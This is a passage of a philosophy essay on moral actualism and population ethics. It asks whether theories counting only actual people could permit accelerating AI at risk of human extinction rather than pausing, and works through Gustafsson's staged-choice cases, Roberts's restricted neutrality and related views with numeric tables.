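Spencer's procedure eliminates neither Accelerate nor Pause, because each is permissible if chosen. The agent must then choose between them by an act of will, as if between two bales of hay, with humanity's survival at stake. Spencer allows that creating Joy differs morally from choosing hay, and claims only that deliberation should work the same way in both cases. Even this limited comparison is much less convincing for extinction.

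The bales are equally good whichever one the donkey eats, so if it ate the left one, the right one would have done just as well. Accelerate and Pause are never equally good, and whichever we chose, we would have to say that the other would have been wrong.

Small improvements also matter less here than in the donkey's case. If we add a handful of hay to one bale, the donkey has a reason to choose it. But if Pause gave existing people 11 instead of 10, or gave later people 900 instead of 90, both options would still survive the procedure. Making Joy twice as happy has no effect either. In this respect, these choices are more like a museum's choice between a painting and a fossil, where slightly improving one doesn't make it the better object. But a museum would surely take a Vermeer over a common ammonite, whereas no improvement in later people's lives, however large, would eliminate Accelerate.

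Spencer's evidence for the comparison is that it seems right in the case of Joy. We don't think careful reflection ought to rule out leaving her uncreated. Few people would say the same about ending humanity. A donkey might as well toss a coin, and a couple who tossed one to decide whether to have a child would seem odd but probably not wicked. But nearly everyone, including people who feel no obligation to have children, would be appalled if a government tossed a coin to choose between human extinction and a pause that reduced existing people's remaining well-being by a sixth.

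An actualist can again appeal to things other than people's interests, such as science and culture. If these are worth more than 2 units and count regardless of who exists, Pause has the higher value in both rows, and Accelerate is wrong whatever we do. But the cabinet's reasons for pausing would still not include the later people themselves, and the reply fails if existing people would gain more from Accelerate than science and culture are worth.

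### Abortion, adoption, changing preferences and beliefs

Spencer also argues that normative variance is not peculiar, because it occurs in several areas of life unrelated to extinction. His first example comes from Elizabeth Harman's early view of abortion, on which a fetus has moral status only if it will in fact develop into a person. If she is right, an abortion is permissible only if it takes place. But philosophers who reject normative variance will treat this as a reason to reject her view, so the example adds little independent support.

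Adoption is a better example. Suppose you can adopt either child A or child B. Adopting A would improve A's life considerably, and adopting B would improve B's life slightly more. Parents may presumably give a smaller benefit to their own child instead of a larger one to somebody else's. If you adopt A, A is your child, so it was permissible to give A the smaller benefit. If you adopt B, you have no special tie to A that could have justified adopting A.

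An opponent can answer that neither child is yours when you choose, so parental partiality can't yet be a reason to choose A. Even if the example works, partiality has limits. A parent may buy her own child a bicycle when the money would do a stranger's child slightly more good, but she may not let a thousand children die to buy it. Strong actualism has no such limit in the extinction case, because if we accelerate, the gains later people would have had count for nothing, however large they are.

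Spencer's third example is a choice about where to live. If you move to Glad City, you will come to prefer cities and be pleased that you live there. If you move to Town, you will develop no preference either way. Suppose a move is prudent if it satisfies the preferences you actually have at least as well as the alternative would. Moving to Glad City is then prudent whatever you do, while moving to Town is prudent only if you move there. The example has the same structure as Joy or Nothing. To match Accelerate and Pause, each place would have to make you prefer it to the other.

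That seems harmless if the two lives are about equally good, but much less so if one of the places is a cult whose members live miserably but learn to want nothing else. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of a drug that would warp your perceptions so that you made terrible choices, seriously harmed yourself and were pleased you had taken it. Nobody would infer that taking the drug was prudent. So when the options differ greatly in value, we don't judge a choice solely by the preferences it produces.

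Holding a belief can also help make it permissible to hold. In one of Spencer's cases, a woman believes something that is unlikely on her evidence, so she shouldn't believe it. She then learns that it is very likely to be true if and only if she believes it. Since she knows she does believe it, it is now likely on her evidence, and she may go on believing it. If she hadn't believed it, she wouldn't have been permitted to believe it.

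This is a convincing example of a permission that depends on what the agent does. But in such cases we often have another standard for choosing. Imagine a patient who will recover if and only if she believes she will. Either belief would be accurate if she held it, so accuracy gives her no reason to prefer one, but she has an excellent reason to prefer the belief that would save her life. A cabinet choosing between Accelerate and Pause would look for a similar reason in the good lives that a pause would make possible, but on strong actualism, those lives are a reason to pause only if the cabinet is going to pause.

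The comparison to decision theory raises the same difficulty. Decision theorists call an option ratifiable if it still has the highest expected value supposing you have decided on it. Bykvist has called weak actualism "ratificationism" because it tests options in a similar way. Some choices have more than one ratifiable option. Suppose you must take one of two boxes, and a very reliable predictor has put money only in the box she expected you to take, $100 if it was the left and $1,000 if it was the right. Whichever box you have decided on, you should expect to find money there and nothing in the other, so both options are ratifiable.

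Most people would still say that you should decide to take the right-hand box, because people who do so get $1,000 instead of $100. They are comparing what you get if you decide one way with what you get if you decide the other, which makes sense because the same person receives the money in both cases. If we did the same with Accelerate and Pause, we would compare 12 with 100 and choose Pause. But most of the 100 goes to people who never exist if we accelerate, so a strong actualist who chose Pause on this basis would be counting the claims of merely possible people.

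Spencer admits that none of his examples is irresistible, but thinks they are numerous and varied enough to make it hard to deny that attractive permission is possible. The case of the self-supporting belief alone seems enough to answer Broome's general claim, if that claim is meant to cover every kind of "ought". It does much less to make the permission to accelerate plausible, since none of the examples requires us to ignore a comparably large loss.

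### Gladness in hindsight

Spencer defends his verdict on Joy and Lesserjoy with an argument from hindsight. The argument assumes that gladness and permissibility go together, which Harman and Kieran Setiya both deny.

Harman begins with reasoning that we all use. If she works on her paper tonight instead of going to a film, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, so she should work on the paper. She then considers a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a child. The girl knows she would love the child and be glad she had it, but it would be a mistake to infer that she should conceive now.

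The first argument works because being glad of an evening's work is a sign that working was the better choice. The girl, by contrast, would be glad because she loved a particular child. That love would make it reasonable for her to prefer that the child exist, even while she recognised that waiting would have been better. But she doesn't love the child yet, so she can't base her decision on that preference.

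More generally, Harman rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which implies that if you expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be no worse informed and no worse a judge of value, you should have it now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same. Reasonable preferences change as we come to love different people. She also points out that Reflection for Desires can apply only after you have decided, since until then you can't predict which choice you will be glad of.

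The girl would be glad either way. If she waited until her twenties, she would have a different child, whom Harman calls Tommy, and would be glad that she hadn't conceived at fourteen and missed having him. Harman still thinks that conceiving now would be unreasonable, because the girl's life would go so much better if she waited, as an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see. This is awkward for Spencer, who takes gladness either way as evidence that each option is permissible if chosen. He could reply that he deliberately left such costs to the parent out of his example. But Accelerate and Pause also have large effects on people who already exist, so his argument from gladness would be no more reliable there than it is in the girl's case.

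Setiya (2014), in *The Ethics of Existence*, describes a case that is closer to Joy or Lesserjoy. A doctor tells you that any child you conceive in the next two months will have a serious, incurable disability but a good life. You have no urgent reason to conceive now, and waiting would not change how many children you have. According to Spencer, Setiya agrees that gladness is appropriate once Lesserjoy exists. They disagree about whether this has any bearing on the original choice.

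Setiya (2016), in *Retrospection*, argues that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the particular facts that give us reasons than to the mere fact that such reasons exist. The parents of Lesserjoy know her jokes and her friends, but they know only that Joy would have been happier. So they can rationally be glad that they had Lesserjoy, even if they had more reason to have Joy.

The same principle could explain why a last generation might feel little regret. People who accelerated and lived on without children would know in detail what they had gained, but they would know only that a great many later people would have had good lives. It would be natural for them to care less about such a general fact, so their mild regret would be weak evidence that nothing of moral importance had been lost.

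Golub (2019), in *Making Peace with Moral Imperfection*, considers people who did something wrong and would not do it again, but don't wish they had acted differently. In one example, Greta took an acting job with a director who she knew had been accused of sexual misconduct. Golub thinks that her attachment to what came of the job, and to the person she has become, can make it rational for her not to wish she had refused, even though she ought to have. Regret would also be rational, and might be required if the wrong were serious enough. So a woman in the last generation could be glad of the friendships she made after acceleration, but her gladness would not show that acceleration was permissible. It also would not be a mistake for her to mourn the people who might have followed her.

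These doubts also apply to gladness about a pause. *The View from Here*, a London Review of Books review of R. Jay Wallace's book of that name, observes that anyone who is glad to be alive must be grateful that they weren't aborted, but their gratitude doesn't determine what reasons a pregnant woman had when she was deciding. Similarly, Cleo's gladness thirty years after a pause doesn't prove that we ought to have paused.

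An opponent of acceleration might instead appeal to both gladness and regret. Harman discusses the principle that if you know you will reasonably be glad if you do something and will reasonably regret it if you don't, you should do it. If people would be glad of a pause and would regret extinction, this principle favours Pause. None of her examples refutes it, because in each one the person would be glad either way. But she thinks the examples give us some reason to distrust this principle too.

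### A resolution that confirms itself

An actualist who weights later people's claims by the chance that those people will exist faces a further problem, because that chance depends partly on what we are going to do. So two people who agree about all the risks can assign different weights if they intend to act differently.

Suppose existing people would live another 40 years on average without advanced AI and another 1,400 with it. The second figure is roughly how long people would live if AI ended ageing and they kept dying at the rate of healthy young adults. Accelerating has a 60% risk of killing everyone. Pausing avoids that risk, but advanced AI then arrives too late to extend existing people's lives. If humanity survives, later people's claims add another 1,400 years for each existing person. We assume the same later people would be born after a pause as after a successful acceleration.

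An agent who is resolved to accelerate thinks there is a 40% chance that later people will exist, and gives their claims a weight of 0.4. For existing people, Accelerate is worth 40% of 1,400, or 560. It is also worth 560 to later people, which the weight reduces to 224, for a total of 784. Pause is worth 40 to existing people and 1,400 to later people, which the weight reduces to 560, for a total of 600, so Accelerate ranks higher.

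An agent resolved to pause is certain that later people will exist, and gives their claims full weight. Accelerate is then worth 560 plus 560, or 1,120, and Pause is worth 40 plus 1,400, or 1,440, so Pause is better.

| | Value of Accelerate | Value of Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved to accelerate, weight 0.4 | 784 | 600 |
| Resolved to pause, weight 1 | 1,120 | 1,440 |

Each agent can check the calculation and find that it supports what they already meant to do. An agent who hasn't decided has to estimate how likely they are to accelerate. On these figures, Accelerate comes out ahead if this probability is above about 63%, and Pause does if it is lower. If they adjust their plans to the result, they become more confident of the option they were leaning towards, which strengthens the case for it. This is the reverse of the loop that Cohen wanted to avoid in Misery, where deciding against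 an option made it look more acceptable.

Not every gamble works this way. In the earlier example with a 10% risk, existing people stood to get 14 if acceleration succeeded or 10 from a pause, and later people stood to get 90. An agent resolved to accelerate gives later people a weight of 0.9, and so values Accelerate at 85.5 and Pause at 91. An agent resolved to pause gives them full weight, and values the options at 93.6 and 100. Pause is better in both cases because later people are likely to exist whatever the agent does, and existing people have little to gain from the gamble.

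The result also depends on the size of the future. With the 60% risk, each option is better when the agent is resolved to take it only if later people's claims come to between about 870 and 2,170 years for each existing person. Below that range, Accelerate is better whatever the agent is resolved to do, and above it, Pause is. A longtermist who expects humanity to last for millions of years would put the figure far above the range, so on this way of weighting claims, Pause would be better even if the agent were resolved to accelerate.

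One objection to this way of weighting claims is that it counts the same risk twice. If the agent accelerates, later people exist only if the gamble succeeds, and in that case they get the full 1,400 years. But the calculation for the agent who is resolved to accelerate discounts those years once for the risk that later people won't exist and again for the risk that the gamble will fail. If we discount them only once, the totals are 1,120 for Accelerate and 600 for Pause, and Accelerate confirms itself however large the future is. It also does so in the 10% example, by 93.6 to 91. Discounting once is more consistent, but then a large enough future can no longer count against a gamble that we were going to take, which was what made the weighted view attractive.

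The problem is worse for an adviser or regulator, who has to judge a choice that someone else has yet to make. Suppose two advisers agree on the 60% risk and on every benefit. One thinks the government is 80% likely to accelerate, so she gives later people a weight of 0.52, and her totals are 851 for Accelerate and 768 for Pause. The other thinks the government is 20% likely to accelerate, so he gives later people a weight of 0.88, and his totals are 1,053 for Accelerate and 1,272 for Pause. They therefore give opposite advice, solely because they disagree about what the government will do. Discounting only once would change the totals but not the advice.

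A company that wanted approval could exploit this by persuading the regulator that the government was going to accelerate anyway, which would improve the moral case for its project without making the technology any safer. And if the government usually follows its advisers, either adviser could recommend an option, expect the government to choose it, and find that the weights now supported the recommendation.

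The regulator could avoid forecasting by reporting only which options would be permissible if chosen. In this example, both would be, so the report would not help ministers choose between them. The regulator could also fix the weights in advance. If it gave full weight to everyone who might exist, it would recommend Pause, by 1,440 to 1,120. If it gave no weight to anyone whose existence depended on the decision, it would recommend Accelerate, by 560 to 40. Neither rule's advice would depend on what the government was likely to do, but the first rule counts people who may never exist as though they certainly will, and the second is necessitarianism.

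## Decisions taken in stages

The cabinet and the regulator in these examples each had one decision to make. A real pause would leave more to decide later, such as how to divide the benefits of AI between people already alive and people born afterwards. Gustafsson argues that if we do what strong actualism requires at every stage, we can make things worse for everyone whose interests it counts. This objection doesn't depend on rejecting normative variance.

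### Predicting our own later choices

In decision theory, a "choice node" is a point at which someone has to choose. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson distinguishes several ways of choosing when one node leads to another, two of which matter here.

Suppose a man is deciding whether to go to the pub. He would most like to have one drink and leave, but he knows that once there he will have five, and he would rather stay at home than have five. If he chooses naively, he picks the plan he likes best and takes the first step without asking whether he will stick to the plan, so he goes to the pub and has five drinks. If he uses backward induction, he starts with the last choice, predicts what he would do, and treats that prediction as settled when he makes the earlier choice. He then compares five drinks with none and stays at home.

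Backward induction fits Jackson and Pargetter's view that what we ought to do now depends on what we would do later. Gustafsson assumes this view at first because he thinks it is better suited than the rival view to someone who counts only actual people.

### A loss to the only person who counts

In Gustafsson's Case One, Alice exists whatever we do, and Bob exists only if we go "down" at the first node.

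| First choice | Second choice | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | None | 3 | Never exists |
| Down | Up | 2 | 5 |
| Down | Down | 4 | 1 |

Gustafsson stipulates that we would go up at each node and that we know this in advance. At the first node, we have no control over what we would do at the second.

If we reached the second node, Bob would exist whatever we did next, so both people would count. Going up would give them a total of 7 and going down a total of 5, so we ought to go up. At the first node, we are in fact going to go up, so Bob will never exist and only Alice counts. She gets 3 if we go up. If we went down, she would get 2, because we would then go up at the second node. So strong actualism requires us to go up at both nodes, and Alice ends up with 3, although she would have had 4 if we had gone down twice.

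This violates a principle that Gustafsson calls Weak Sequential Status-Confined Pareto, which says that if one available sequence of choices has a better outcome than another for everyone whose interests matter, it can't be true that we ought to make every choice in the worse sequence. An actualist might object that if we had gone down twice, Bob would have counted too, and 4 and 1 would have been unfair to him. Gustafsson calls this a distraction, because we are not going to go down, so by the actualist's own standard Bob's interests don't matter.

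The case depends on its stages. If we could choose among all three outcomes at once, leaving Alice alone with 3 would be wrong if we did it, because she could have had 4. But strong actualism makes the same outcome obligatory when we reach it through two separate decisions.

Gustafsson's argument needs only the principle that if one outcome is better than a second for everyone who counts, it is also better than any outcome that differs from the second only in which of these people gets which level of well-being. For example, an outcome with 2 for Alice and 5 for Bob is better for both than one with 1 for Alice and 4 for Bob. By the principle, it is also better than one with 4 for Alice and 1 for Bob, which swaps their levels in the worse outcome. The argument doesn't require adding up well-being, and people who care mainly about equality or the worst off can accept it too.

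Some philosophers distrust backward induction because it can require us to predict that people will choose rationally even after they have chosen irrationally. Gustafsson does not rely on this assumption, because going up at the first node ends the sequence.

Necessitarians and presentists can face this problem too. A necessitarian ignores Bob at the first node but has to count him at the second, where he exists under every remaining option. A presentist does the same if Bob has been born by the second node. Both would go up at each node and leave Alice with 3. A total utilitarian counts Bob throughout, and so goes down and then up, for a total of 7. Weak actualism does not strictly violate the principle, because at the first node it permits both options and requires neither. But it still permits us to go up and leave Alice worse off than she could have been.

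### An AI pause that existing people reject

We can apply Case One to AI. Alice stands for people alive now and Bob for everyone born later. The option Accelerate gives existing people 3 and leads to extinction. After a pause, safe AI arrives, and the government must decide how to spend the income from it. By then, later people are certain to exist.

| Policy | Existing people | Later people |
|---|---|---|
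| Accelerate | 3 | Never exist |
| Pause, then share the benefits | 2 | 5 |
| Pause, then favour existing people | 4 | 1 |

The cabinet expects that after a pause it would share the benefits with later people, because they would then have claims on it. People alive today would get 2 if it paused and shared, but 3 if it accelerated, so it accelerates. If it had paused and then spent most of the income on medicine and pensions for people alive today, they would have had 4, and later people would still have had lives worth living. The cabinet therefore brings about human extinction, and leaves its own citizens worse off than they could have been, because it expects that it would treat later people fairly.

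Existing people gained from extinction when Accelerate had 12 and Pause had 10, but here extinction leaves them worse off than the best pause would. The result also depends on how fair the cabinet expects to be. If it thought it would probably favour existing people after a pause, they could expect more than 3 from pausing, and accelerating would be wrong. The case for letting descendants exist is therefore stronger when a generation expects to treat them less fairly.

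### A loss to everyone who exists

In Case One, the outcome that would have been better for Alice also contained Bob. Case Two removes this complication.

| First choice | Second choice | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | None | 2 | Never exists |
| Down | Up | 1 | 7 |
| Down | Down | 3 | Never exists |

We again know that we would go up at each node. If we reached the second node, we would go up and create Bob, so he would count, and going up would have a total of 8, compared with 3 for going down. At the first node, only Alice is actual, and she gets 2 from going up and 1 from going down. So the total version of actualism requires us to go up at both nodes, which leaves Alice living alone with 2 when she could have lived alone with 3. The average version gives the same verdicts, since the averages at the second node are 4 for going up and 3 for going down.

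Gustafsson considers the result in Case Two more worrying than the one in Case One. It violates Weak Sequential Fixed-Population Pareto, which applies when the same people exist in two outcomes and one is better for all of them. Under this principle, if we could have reached the better outcome through some sequence of choices, it can't be true that we ought to make every choice leading to the worse one. Nobody can defend the result by pointing to Bob, because he doesn't exist in either outcome.

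In an AI version of the case, existing people could accelerate AI development and be the last generation, with a welfare of 2, or pause it and be a more comfortable last generation, with a welfare of 3. They accelerate because they expect that after a pause they would have children and make large sacrifices for them.

The case depends heavily on what we would do at the second node. If we would go down there, Bob would not be actual, and going down would be right, by 3 to 1. Going down would also be right at the first node, by 3 to 2. So actualism supports two complete plans, each right for people disposed to follow it, even though one leaves everyone who exists worse off than the other would.

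Presentists and necessitarians avoid this problem, because Bob doesn't yet exist at the second node and we can still choose not to create him. They go down twice and Alice gets 3. An actualist who rejects Comparability and doesn't use totals or averages can also go down twice, since creating Bob leaves Alice worse off by 2 and is not better for him than never existing. Case Two is therefore a narrower problem than Case One, because it arises only for actualists who think that Bob's good life can justify creating him once we are going to do so.

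### Planning on what we could do later

An actualist might blame backward induction and instead adopt possibilism, the view that we ought to follow the best plan we could carry out, whether or not we would stick to it. In Case One, we will in fact go up at the first node, so only Alice counts there. The best plan for her is to go down twice, so we ought to go down. But if we reached the second node, we would go up, and both people would count, so there we ought to go up. Someone who made both choices would leave Alice with 2, when going up at the start would have given her 3, so actualism still violates the first principle.

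Possibilism does prevent the violation in Case Two, because the choices we ought to make there lead to an outcome that contains Bob. Gustafsson therefore adds Case Three, in which there can be three choices:

| Sequence of choices | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | Never exists |
| Down, up, up | −2 | −2 |
| Down, up, down | −1 | Never exists |
| Down, down | 2 | −8 |

We would again go up at every node. At the first node, only Alice counts, and the best plan for her is to go down twice, which gives her 2, so we ought to go down. If we reached the second or third node, we would go on to create Bob, so both would count. The best remaining plan would be to go up and then down, since its total is −1 and the other totals are −4 and −6. If we made all the choices we ought to make, Alice would be alone with −1, whereas she would have been alone with 1 if we had gone up at the start.

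Someone could object that going up violates the theory at the first node, so the theory isn't responsible for what would follow if we complied. Gustafsson replies that we would violate it at some node whichever sequence we took. For example, if we actually went down, up and down, Bob would never exist, and at the second node we ought to have gone down for Alice's sake. We can comply with the theory at any single node, but not at every node in a sequence. So switching to possibilism brings back a form of the dilemma that led philosophers to revise strong actualism.

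### Binding ourselves before we pause

The cabinet could try to commit itself in advance by pausing and, at the same time, passing a constitutional amendment that guarantees existing people the larger share. Gustafsson's stipulations exclude this, since at the first node we have no control over the second, but real governments sometimes have such control.

If the cabinet accelerates, only existing people count, and they would have had 4 under a binding pause, so accelerating is now wrong. If it chooses the binding pause, later people count too. The total is then 5, but an ordinary pause followed by sharing would have given 7, so the binding pause is also wrong. Only the ordinary pause is right if chosen.

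The cabinet's power to bind itself therefore makes acceleration wrong, even though the cabinet could never rightly use this power. But if the amendment would cause unrest that made existing people worse off by more than 1 unit, accelerating would again be obligatory if chosen. Similarly, in the earlier example of Plunder, the verdict on extinction depended on whether a more selfish policy was available.

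A cabinet without such powers might resolve to favour existing people and keep to its resolution. But at the second node, strong actualism requires it to share. Gustafsson, defending a similar argument about rational preferences in an online forum, replied that what we could have chosen earlier should not concern us at the later node. A promise might be different, since existing people who had accepted the pause only because the government promised them the larger share could fairly complain if it broke its word. But appealing to the promise gives weight to something other than people's interests, and the promise would have to matter more than the 2 units of well-being lost by keeping it.

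An actualist could also say that the outcome with 4 was never available, because the cabinet can't make its later self act unfairly. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson considers a similar defence of people with cyclic preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. He accepts that their first choice may be rational given their preferences, but blames those preferences for making the better outcome unavailable.

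The comparison with actualism is imperfect because cyclic preferences look like a fault in themselves, whereas most moral theories would also tell the cabinet to share once later people were certain to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* allows that inconsistency over time may be inevitable for an agent with no lasting concerns. The actualist's concerns change between the two nodes, because Bob's claims appear only at the second. But that change is a weak defence at the first node, because the cabinet already knows that pausing would give those claims force and treats this as a reason against pausing.

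### Keeping the actual world fixed

Gustafsson considers another way to apply the theory, which he calls Super-Strong Actualism. Only people who exist in the actual world count, even at nodes we never reach. In Case One, we go up at the first node, so Bob isn't actual and doesn't count at the second node either. Going down at the second node would then be right, because Alice would get 4 instead of 2. If we predict that we would go down there, we ought to go down at the first node too.

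Gustafsson asks how anyone could apply the theory in this way. If we were at the second node, we would have gone down at the first, and we could not know that this was not the actual world. In the AI illustration, ministers who had paused would have to conclude that the babies born since were merely possible, because the government had really accelerated. Backward induction requires predicting what people would do at the later node, and people there would not reason like this.

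He adds that the view can permit needless harm at nodes we don't reach. Suppose that going down twice would give Alice 2 instead of 4. At the second node, she would get 2 either way, while Bob would get 5 if we went up and 1 if we went down. If Bob doesn't count, we have no reason to give him 5 rather than 1. A defender could reply that this harm never happens, but the first objection would remain. The view also undermines its own advice. If we followed it and went down at the first node, Bob would become actual, and we would have to count him at the second node.

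### Looking ahead for the people each option creates

Michael St Jules, who writes about ethics on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a choice like the cabinet's. In *Repugnance and replacement* (2024), he discusses three possible futures described by the philosopher Michael Huemer. In A, a million people have excellent lives at welfare level 100. In A+, the same million are at level 101, and another 99 million people are at level 1. In Z, all hundred million are at level 3. The existing people do best in A+, next best in A and worst in Z, just as Alice does best if we go down twice and worst if we go down and then up.

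St Jules suspects that we should choose A. He thinks A+ is too unfair to the extra people when Z is available, and that once they existed we would switch to Z if we could. He argues that if existing people foresee this and stay with A, they harm only themselves, and no one else will exist to complain.

This is a reasonable defence of a group that knowingly accepts a small loss to avoid treating others unfairly. It is less convincing for a cabinet that imposes the loss on billions of people, many of whom would have preferred to pause and share. It also doesn't help with Case Two, where Alice could have had 3 without anyone being treated unfairly.

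*The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry* (Adelstein 2024) presents a case in which such a refusal looks much stranger. One button creates a happy person who will live to 70 and gives a stranger an extra year of life. A second button would take back the stranger's year and let the new person live to 90. Adelstein thinks we should press both, and infers that we have some reason to create a happy person. He considers the reply that we should refuse to press the first button because we would then press the second. He thinks it is irrational to turn down a good act because it would lead us to do something else worthwhile. He calls such backward induction perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument, but thinks it has significant drawbacks.

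The cabinet has a better excuse than someone who refuses to press Adelstein's first button, because pausing and sharing leaves existing people 1 unit worse off, while pressing both buttons leaves the stranger no worse off than before. But an actualist who uses backward induction to answer Adelstein can't easily reject it when Gustafsson uses it.

Others think that consistency over time supports the procreation asymmetry. Nakamura (2026) argues in a conference paper that creating a miserable person is impermissible because it conflicts with how we would judge the act afterwards, whereas declining to create a happy person involves no such conflict.

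In a comment on *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), a forum post published under the pseudonym Impartial Partially, St Jules called weak actualism "myopic" in choices among three or more options. He suggested repairing it by using backward induction on behalf of the people who would exist given each option. When A, A+ and Z are all available at once, weak actualism rules out A because its inhabitants would be better off in A+, and rules out A+ because its inhabitants would be better off on the whole in Z. Only Z is left. This is a form of the Repugnant Conclusion, on which we should prefer an enormous population with lives barely worth living to a smaller one with excellent lives.

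This would imply, roughly, that A is permissible after all. Its inhabitants would prefer A+, but if they moved there, everyone in A+ would have reason to move on to Z, which is much worse for the original million. So they should stay in A. The same reasoning would let Wilma remain childless, because having a miserable child would commit her to the cure, which would leave her with 2 instead of 10.

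But the proposal doesn't help the cabinet's citizens. If the cabinet could choose directly among the three AI policies, both strong and weak actualism would rule out Accelerate, because existing people could have had 4. St Jules's proposal makes Accelerate permissible, because the policy that gives them 4 would be replaced by sharing. The single decision then allows extinction, as the staged one does.

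Backward induction also needs a last step to start from, and there may not be one when all the options are available at once. In the simpler case where Wilma could gain slightly by creating a child in agony, choosing either option makes the other preferable. The reasoning never settles on one, so the proposal needs another rule to forbid creating the child.

St Jules compares his reasoning about A with a method from the economist Partha Dasgupta. In the version St Jules describes, we first discard any outcome that is worse than another with the same number of people, and then choose the remaining outcome that is best for the people who will exist whatever we do. In *Actualism, asymmetry and extinction* (2025), he says he plans to generalize this method so that any way of comparing two options can be extended to choices among three or more. In the AI illustration, with equal numbers of people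 after either kind of pause, the method discards the pause that favours existing people, since sharing is better overall. It then recommends Accelerate over sharing, by 3 to 2.

St Jules points out a weakness in the first step. If Z contained one extra person, its population would no longer match that of A+, so A+ would survive the first step and the method would recommend it. In the AI illustration, one extra birth under the sharing policy would change the recommendation from extinction to a pause that favoured existing people. St Jules suggests discarding an outcome whenever another is better according to several theories of value, such as total and average utilitarianism. With that change, the method still recommends A in Huemer's example, because A has a higher average than A+ or Z and so survives the first step. In the AI illustration, however, if existing and later people are equally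 numerous, pausing and sharing has the highest total and average welfare. The method then discards the other two policies, including Accelerate, and recommends sharing, with or without the extra birth.

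## Views that permit extinction without actualism, and their critics

Presentism and weak actualism permit a generation to end humanity painlessly, whether or not it actually does. Actualism therefore can't be the only source of this permission. Some philosophers hold that people who never exist matter as much as anyone, yet see nothing wrong with there being a last generation that lives well. If they are right, refuting actualism would do little to show that extinction is wrong.

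### Glover's infertility pill

Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that gives people the best lives they could have but leaves them infertile. If everyone takes it, nobody dies early and nobody is ever born again. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, adds numbers to the case:

| | Many people refuse the pill | Everyone takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Each existing person | 8 | 10 |
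| Each later person | 10 | Never exists |

As Roberts points out, the case is hard to imagine. People enjoy having babies and enjoy other people's babies, and they can't get well-being from a pill. We have to suppose that the 10 already accounts for whatever people would lose by living in a world without children.

The pill resembles the version of Accelerate in which everyone lives on without children. Strong actualism with totals again implies that whichever option is chosen is obligatory.

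In a 2024 paper, McMahan used the pill to explain why he thinks human extinction would be the worst practically possible outcome. Taking the pill would be better for everyone alive, so if it would still make things worse, as he believes, the reason must concern the people who could have had good lives and never will. On Roberts's account, McMahan makes three claims about these people. They matter for their own sakes, not only because their well-being would add to a total. They matter even if they never become actual, so moral actualism is false. And anyone who comes into existence with a good life receives a benefit, although McMahan does not say that existing is better for her than never existing.

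### Losses that nobody is there to suffer

Roberts accepts all three claims, and also accepts that existing can be better for a person than never existing. But she thinks McMahan still hasn't shown that extinction is bad.

In Roberts's terms, a person suffers a loss in an outcome if another available outcome would have been better for her. So if everyone takes the pill, each later person suffers a loss, because she could have had a life worth 10. McMahan needs the further claim that these losses count against an outcome as much as the losses of people who live in it. Roberts denies this. According to her "loss distinction thesis", everybody matters morally, but a person's loss in an outcome counts only if she exists in that outcome.

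The thesis rests on what Roberts calls the "existence condition", under which one outcome can be worse than another, and choosing it wrong, only if someone exists in it who would have been better off in some available alternative. If everyone takes the pill, each person who exists has 10 and could not have had more, so the outcome isn't worse and taking the pill wasn't wrong. This verdict doesn't depend on what people actually do. If a generation refuses the pill and its descendants flourish, Roberts's view still implies that taking it would have been permissible, whereas strong actualism implies that it would have been wrong.

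In Roberts's own example of extinction, existing people have 10 whether or not anybody comes after them, and she concludes that extinction is neither better nor worse than survival. With Glover's pill, each existing person has 2 less if humanity survives, so another of Roberts's principles applies. It covers cases where everyone in a smaller population would also exist in a larger one. If the larger outcome is worse for somebody in it, and the smaller outcome is worse for nobody in it, then the larger outcome is worse. By this principle, survival is worse than painless extinction in Glover's case, however many happy people it would contain.

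Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes "equivalence" views, on which extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about, from "further-loss" views, on which the end of humanity is an additional loss. McMahan's view belongs with the further-loss views, and Roberts's is much closer to equivalence. Torres also recognises pro-extinctionist views, on which it would be better if humanity ended.

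Roberts calls her position "restricted neutrality". The restriction is that no available outcome would be better still for the additional people. She needs it because of an argument from John Broome. Suppose later people could have either 10 or 12, with nobody else affected. If the future with 12 is exactly as good as extinction and better than the future with 10, then the future with 10 is worse than extinction. The same reasoning applies to the choice between Accelerate and the two pauses that would leave Cleo a rich or a shabby world. If existing people fare equally well under all three, the shabby pause is worse than extinction, even though Cleo would have a good life and be glad of it. Roberts also offers a weaker restriction that ignores any better alternative that is morally impermissible, but this makes no difference when the better alternative is permissible, as the rich pause is.

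Her case against actualism also has three options. One person could live alone with a well-being of 10. He could instead have 12 while a second person has only 1, perhaps because she is his slave or organ donor. Or both could have 5. It seems fine for him to live alone. But if he does, an actualist counts only him, and he would have been better off with the second person at 1. Roberts explains that this is no objection to his living alone, because the second person matters even if she never exists, and her well-being in the second option would have been avoidably low.

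The revised forms of actualism had the same trouble with Plunder. They condemned Accelerate because existing people could have gained more from an atrocity. Roberts can say that the atrocity's victims matter, so forgoing its gains does not count against Accelerate. Her view therefore avoids the dependence on choice and one of the revisions' worst results, and it still permits extinction.

### Parity between happy and miserable children

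McMahan replies that if creating a miserable child makes things worse, so does failing to create a happy one. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to create a child who would live in agony. That child matters for her own sake whether or not we create her, and a great deal is at stake for her. McMahan argues that both points are equally true of a happy child.

Roberts replies that the parity is extensive but incomplete. The miserable child's loss counts because she suffers it in the outcome where she exists, while the happy child's loss doesn't count because she suffers it in the outcome where she doesn't exist. Roberts adds that McMahan can't just assume that the happy child's loss counts, since that is the point in dispute.

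This answers the charge of inconsistency, but an opponent may feel that the thesis just restates the asymmetry. To support it, Roberts appeals to the idea that our parents owed us good treatment once they had us but never owed us existence. She also asks whether someone who mistreats one child could make up for it by creating twenty happy ones. Surely they couldn't, but the example proves less than it seems to. Most people would also say that rescuing twenty strangers' children doesn't make up for mistreating your own, and nobody infers from this that the strangers' losses don't matter.

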